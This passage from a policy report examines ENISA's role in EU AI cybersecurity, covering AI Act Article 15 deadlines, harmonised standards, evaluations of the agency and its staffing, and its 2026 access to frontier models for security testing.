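The original proposal, as quoted in ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), was narrower. It covered poisoned datasets, adversarial examples and model flaws, with measures to "prevent and control" attacks. Lawmakers added the other two kinds of attack to the final text, which also requires providers to detect, respond to and resolve attacks. A provider who breaks the rules on high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

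Lawmakers originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for the rules on AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, largely because the standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

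A tumour classifier would normally be a medical device that needs outside approval, so it counts as high-risk and the later date applies. If the hospital buys the system, the manufacturer must meet Article 15, while the hospital must follow the instructions and monitor the system's performance. A hospital that builds its own may take on the provider's duties. This could still change, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices into a part of the Act where Article 15 would not apply to them directly.

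### Harmonised standards and who writes them

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or which defences to use. A harmonised standard is supposed to fill that gap. A company may choose another method, but if it follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Most companies will probably follow the standard for that reason.

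The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, for AI standards in May 2023. They missed the original April 2025 deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The draft cybersecurity standard is numbered prEN 18282. A finished standard gives a presumption of compliance only once its reference appears in the Official Journal.

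This is separate from EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published in early 2026. EN 304 223 is a European standard, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

ENISA foresaw some of the difficulty. In March 2023, Bezombes and colleagues argued that AI is essentially software, so general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 could reduce many of the risks if someone explained how to apply them. For example, existing quality standards cover data manipulation without mentioning poisoning, and guidance could make the connection. But they also found gaps that guidance alone would not close:

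- Existing standards did not fully cover the tracing of data and AI components through their life cycles. For the hospital, that would include a record of who labelled each scan.
- Defences against poisoning and adversarial examples were still the subject of active research, and some were too immature to standardise.
- An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate applies to an organisation, so it doesn't show that a particular model is secure.
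- No standard adequately described the skills needed by the people who audit and test AI systems.

The second gap is the most serious for Article 15, because the law names attacks for which nobody has a dependable defence. A standard can require a provider to assess the risk, choose suitable measures and test them, but it can't guarantee that those measures will work.

ENISA also has a permanent seat on the advisory forum that the AI Act created, as do CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The forum gives technical advice to the Commission and the European AI Board, which is made up of member states. It can give opinions and recommendations, including on standards, but it can't adopt a standard or make anyone follow ENISA's reports.

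OWASP is more directly involved in the drafting. By its own account, the AI Exchange has supplied text through formal liaison arrangements for the European cybersecurity standard and for ISO/IEC 27090, an international guide to threats against AI systems. The project's founder, Rob van der Veer, is also an editor of the European standard. Outsiders can't easily check how much of the AI Exchange's text remains, because the working drafts are not public.

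The evidence for NIST's influence on the European standards is weaker than the evidence for OWASP's contribution. Bezombes and colleagues concentrated on bodies whose standards can become harmonised, and mentioned the AI RMF only in passing. NIST's ideas may well reach Europe through ISO/IEC, because NIST staff take part in its committees and CEN and CENELEC can adopt the resulting standards.

### Do American documents or EU law have more influence?

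The American documents probably have more influence on what security teams do today. ENISA borrowed from SP 800-53 and recommended the AI RMF, while NIST's draft overlays show no sign of drawing on ENISA's work. Some of NIST's work also carries legal weight. US federal agencies have to use SP 800-53, and a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a possible defence if they follow the generative AI profile of NIST's AI RMF. None of this shows how many private companies follow NIST's advice, though.

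The argument for greater European reach depends on the AI Act. An American manufacturer that sells a high-risk medical classifier in the EU must meet the same requirements as a French one, and it may prefer to build one version for every market. Once the EU cites a cybersecurity standard, that standard could shape products sold outside Europe too.

ENISA's guidance does not automatically have the same legal reach as the AI Act and its standards. A manufacturer can't prove that it complies with Article 15 by ticking off ENISA's 37 controls. It could use those controls, the AI Exchange or the NIST taxonomy to prepare its risk assessment while it waits for the standard.

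Certification could give ENISA's work more legal weight. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers. ENISA prepares these schemes when the Commission asks, but Bezombes and colleagues noted in 2023 that the Commission had not yet requested one for AI.

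## How does ENISA work with the others, and what do outside assessments say of it?

ENISA's main American partner is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure. ENISA also works with MITRE on a catalogue of software flaws, but it lists no formal agreement with NIST or OWASP. Outside assessments mostly describe ENISA as respected but understaffed for its growing number of tasks, and very few of their findings concern AI.

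### What does the arrangement with CISA cover?

ENISA and CISA signed a working arrangement in December 2023. ENISA described three areas of cooperation:

- awareness and training, including American participation in some EU exercises;
- exchanges on how to put cybersecurity laws into practice, for example on incident reporting and the handling of vulnerabilities;
- more systematic sharing of information about threats.

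AI security is not on the list, though either side could raise it under any of these headings. According to *ENISA: Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a study by the technology policy think tank interface, the European Commission has to approve arrangements like this one in advance, and they can't create legal obligations for the EU or its member states.

*International Cooperation*, ENISA's overview of its foreign partners, lists CISA and two Ukrainian authorities but not NIST, MITRE or OWASP. ENISA has still drawn on NIST's and MITRE's work, which it can do without an agreement because the documents are public. Its link to OWASP is more distant, since the two contribute to work on the AI Act by separate routes.

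For its own AI work, ENISA has sought partners mainly in Europe. Digital Watch's *ENISA launches working group on AI cybersecurity* describes a group with 15 members from companies, public bodies, universities and associations, and seven observers from European bodies, including the Commission, Europol and ETSI.

### The vulnerability catalogue shared with MITRE

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that a software maker and its customers know they are discussing the same flaw. CISA pays for the programme and MITRE runs it. Several hundred organisations assign the numbers, each under a "root" that recruits, trains and supervises it.

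ENISA became a root in November 2025. By August 2026, it had 20 of these organisations under it: 12 it had recruited and eight it had taken over from MITRE. One that moved was DIVD, a Dutch group that finds and reports vulnerabilities. DIVD's *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA* described the group's relationship with MITRE as good but said that American budget cuts and changing priorities had shown the danger of relying on one organisation in one country.

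ENISA now wants to become a top-level root, a status that only CISA and MITRE hold. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who runs ENISA's vulnerability services, hoped to achieve this in 2026 or early 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026).

This cooperation is substantial, but it does little to align the two bodies' AI taxonomies. A CVE number identifies one flaw in one product, such as a bug in a machine-learning library. ATLAS describes methods of attack, many of which, like poisoning a dataset, don't depend on any particular bug.

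### Why do national agencies sign for Europe?

Much of the best-known joint guidance on AI security was published without ENISA. The 2025 edition of the NIST attack taxonomy has a co-author from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In February 2025, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, led guidance on AI risks that other national agencies co-signed. In May 2026, agencies from five countries published joint guidance on AI agents.

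This is partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and some governments resist any EU involvement in it. ENISA's legal basis is the internal market, so it can readily advise on the security of products sold across the EU. It has a weaker claim to speak about espionage or attacks by foreign states, which guidance on AI often touches on alongside product security.

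Signing is also simpler for a national agency such as ANSSI, which answers to one government. ENISA has to coordinate with the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service, and every member state has a seat on its management board. In December 2024 the member states asked for more clarity about ENISA's international work and insisted that the board be told about it in good time, as interface notes.

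ENISA can still sign joint guidance. In February 2023 it issued an alert about Chinese hacking groups, a more delicate subject than poisoned training data, with CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions. But a French company looking for joint advice on AI is more likely to find guidance signed by ANSSI than by ENISA.

### The Commission's evaluation

The Commission must evaluate ENISA every five years. It published its latest findings on 20 January 2026 in a short report to Parliament and the Council and a longer staff document. Both are based on a study that contractors finished in December 2024. The evidence mostly ends in 2023, before the AI Act became law.

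Contractors for the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2026) held 52 interviews about ENISA, collected 209 survey replies, ran two workshops and reviewed the agency's records. The Commission criticised the result for "a certain positive bias", largely because so many interviewees worked for ENISA. The Commission's *Report on the evaluation of the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA)* (2026) adds that there were too few indicators to measure the agency's effectiveness, so the analysis relied mainly on interviews and surveys.

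The findings on the agency as a whole are mixed:

- ENISA planned 219 pieces of work between 2017 and 2022 and fully delivered 203.
- In 2022, 93% of stakeholders were satisfied with the value ENISA added to policy work. However, 44% of those surveyed for the evaluation, and 50% of industry representatives, said ENISA met their needs only "somewhat" or less.
- Readers wanted shorter and more practical reports, and had trouble finding their way around ENISA's website.
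- Between 2017 and 2023, ENISA had only 74% to 90% of its posts filled, and it struggled to recruit and keep senior experts.

The delivery figure is the least informative of these, because an agency can publish everything it planned and still be of little use. The complaint about practicality is more serious for ENISA's AI reports, and the long, unranked threat list from 2020 supports it.

AI appears mainly as an example. The European Commission cites the AI working group that ENISA set up in 2020 as evidence that the agency responds to new needs. None of the main findings concerns the quality of ENISA's AI taxonomies or controls.

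The findings on certification do matter for AI, because certificates could play a part under Article 15. ENISA's first certification scheme, for general digital products, took 55 months from request to adoption according to the staff document, or 57 according to the report. At that pace, an AI scheme requested today would not be ready until 2031. The Commission blames inexperience, complicated approval procedures and its own staff shortages, among other things, so a later scheme might go faster. But a second scheme, for cloud services, stalled in a political argument over whether data must stay in Europe.

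The Commission is not a fully independent judge of ENISA either. It has votes on ENISA's management and executive boards, and it drafts the EU budget, which provides most of ENISA's money.

### What did interface find?

For its 2025 study, interface examined EU laws, ENISA's annual reports, Council agendas, budget figures and the public responses to the Commission's evaluation. It identified six problems that overlap a good deal. ENISA works among many other bodies with similar tasks, faces rising expectations, and has moved into operational work that borders on national security. Its work has also become more political and more international, and its requests for staff and money go unmet.

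The study gives examples of the last problem. For 2024 ENISA asked for another €8 million and the equivalent of 17.5 full-time staff, and received neither. For 2025 it asked for six more staff and about €3 million. It got two posts, tied to a new law on product security, but not the budget increase it had requested.

Like the Commission, interface wants ENISA to set clearer priorities, but it also argues that the EU should either fund all the tasks it has given the agency or take some of them away. This is the stronger position, because better planning can help ENISA choose which work to cut back but can't do much about the shortage of staff. In 2022, ENISA moved the equivalent of about 10.5 staff to a new programme that helps member states prevent and respond to cyberattacks, and the Commission concedes that work on skills and awareness suffered as a result.

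Little of the study is about AI. ENISA had monthly contact with the Commission on the AI Act in 2023, and Microsoft and the industry association ITI asked the agency to pay more attention to AI and quantum computing. Businesses wrote most of the responses that interface used to describe stakeholders' expectations, so the expectations it describes probably reflect the wishes of companies better than those of hospitals or city councils.

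### What did ENISA's own advisers ask for?

Only one of these assessments is devoted to AI. It comes from ENISA's Advisory Group, which is not fully external, although its opinions don't bind ENISA or represent its official position. In *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (2025), Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues proposed what the agency should do but did not evaluate its past work. They did not cost or rank their proposals.

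Their main requests were for practical tools:

- a guide to best practice for securing AI systems;
- a simple risk worksheet for small organisations;
- baselines, meaning minimum security requirements for different kinds of AI system;
- metrics and benchmarks for checking whether a system meets them;
- standard contract clauses for governments that buy AI.

ENISA had already published 37 controls in 2021 and a collection of good practices in 2023. Its own advisers still wanted a practical guide two years later, which suggests that they did not think those reports were enough.

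Baselines and metrics would fill a gap. For example, the 2021 algorithms report recommends that the owner of a tumour classifier test it for poisoning, but doesn't specify how well the model has to do. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues would prefer to derive baselines from existing standards, or have a private body oversee them, as Euro NCAP does for car safety. That would be sensible, since a separate ENISA baseline could conflict with the harmonised standard for Article 15.

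The group also wanted ENISA to create a process for reporting vulnerabilities in AI systems and to include an attack on an AI model in Cyber Europe, its large-scale crisis exercise. The group could not advise on certification, because EU law excludes that subject from its role. Many of its proposals would need cooperation from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

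Beltrán Pardo and colleagues said ENISA needed the skills, capabilities and strategy to deal with AI across the whole agency, and warned that adding more projects to its work programme would not meet the need. An agency-wide approach depends on money and staff.

### How small is ENISA?

In 2023 ENISA had a budget of €44 million and 113 staff, according to interface. About a third of the budget, €15 million, was for the programme that helps member states with cyberattacks. In 2007, when ENISA had 56 staff, an evaluation recommended at least 100. The agency did not pass that number until 2021, when it had far more work to do.

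NIST has a budget of more than $1 billion a year and roughly 3,000 staff, while MITRE brings in more than $2 billion a year. These figures are a poor guide to how much each spends on AI security, because NIST also runs physics laboratories and keeps the official time, and much of MITRE's work is on defence and aviation. ENISA also has wider duties, as it has to support 27 countries and help carry out several large cybersecurity laws. But NIST and MITRE do have many more specialists to call on to update their taxonomies, which may help explain why those are still changing and ENISA's are not.

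In January 2026, alongside its evaluation, the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would give ENISA more resources. Parliament and the Council must both agree on it before it becomes law. They also decide the EU's annual budget, within a long-term plan that runs until the end of 2027, so any lasting increase will depend on the next plan.

### Does anyone use ENISA's AI work?

EU law often mentions ENISA, and under the AI Act the Commission should cooperate with the agency on the cybersecurity of AI systems. But a law can give ENISA a task without adopting its list of threats. Article 15 of the Act mentions poisoning and adversarial examples, as ENISA's reports do, but researchers were using both terms long before ENISA did, so the shared wording is weak evidence that the Act drew on ENISA's list.

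The European Commission counted 65 references to ENISA's reports, analyses and studies at EU and national level in 2022. It does not say how many were to work on AI, or whether anyone changed a decision because of them. It also counted 286 ENISA publications between 2017 and 2023, of which only 21 were about emerging technologies, the listed topic closest to AI.

Companies were less positive in the evaluation. They reported that they often relied on international ISO/IEC standards instead of ENISA's schemes, and some found its guidelines redundant. This criticism concerned ENISA's work in general, but it probably applies to AI too, because many of the 37 controls restate ordinary security measures that the ISO/IEC standards already cover.

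Foundjem and colleagues did not use ENISA's lists to gather the threats for their study, which gives a similar impression, though it is a single case. Overall, there is good evidence that EU institutions ask ENISA for advice, but very little that security teams use its AI taxonomies.

### ENISA and frontier AI in 2026

In July 2026, ENISA (2026) published a paper on frontier models, the most capable AI models. It is mainly about attackers who use AI, whereas the 2020, 2021 and 2023 reports were mainly about attacks on AI systems.

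The main concern is that AI can now find a software flaw and help turn it into a working attack within hours or even minutes, leaving software makers less time to fix it than they used to have. One unnamed company told ENISA that it recorded about 80 CVEs in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the same quarter of 2026. When it began using frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day. This is a single company's account, and several of the paper's other figures come from firms that sell security products, but the trend is hard to dispute.

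ENISA acknowledged that its own capacity and that of manufacturers and national response teams "may need further reinforcement or reconsideration" to handle a large wave of new vulnerabilities. It proposed common EU benchmarks for testing the security of advanced models. It also reported that European organisations need access to such models and need to develop their own. One of its more original ideas is to pool European data on incidents and malicious software, with strong safeguards, to train defensive AI and gain leverage when negotiating with suppliers.

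The European Commission gave ENISA more work in the same month, when it published its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* on 7 July. Under the plan, the Commission and ENISA will develop a blueprint for secure access to advanced AI for cybersecurity. The plan also includes a platform where hospitals, energy companies and other critical organisations can test AI tools safely.

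By then ENISA was waiting for access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) outlines the talks. Anthropic announced the model's abilities in April. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice. The company had agreed in principle by June, but the two still had to settle how ENISA would use the model securely. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access.

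OpenAI gave ENISA access faster. ENISA was able to test GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, and *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency already had an earlier OpenAI model built for cybersecurity.

This arguably makes ENISA more important, because it can now check some of the companies' claims itself, and what it learns could help national agencies prepare for attacks before similar models become widely available. ENISA expects openly downloadable models to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months, so even a few months' notice would be valuable, and more immediately useful than anything in most of its earlier AI reports.

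The case that ENISA is dependent is at least as strong. The AI Act gives powers over general-purpose models to the AI Office, not to ENISA, and the agency had to negotiate for access to Mythos. The Commission has not said whether political pressure made a difference. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA also did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic or OpenAI were slower or less willing next time, ENISA would have no comparable European model to test instead.

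ENISA's funding is also uncertain. Much of the money for its newer operational work comes through separate agreements with the Commission, each for a particular task. These include one of €12 million for a platform where manufacturers will report exploited vulnerabilities, and one of €2.55 million to continue the programme against cyberattacks until December 2027. These agreements let ENISA take on new work quickly, but make it hard to offer permanent jobs to the specialists who could test a model like Mythos.
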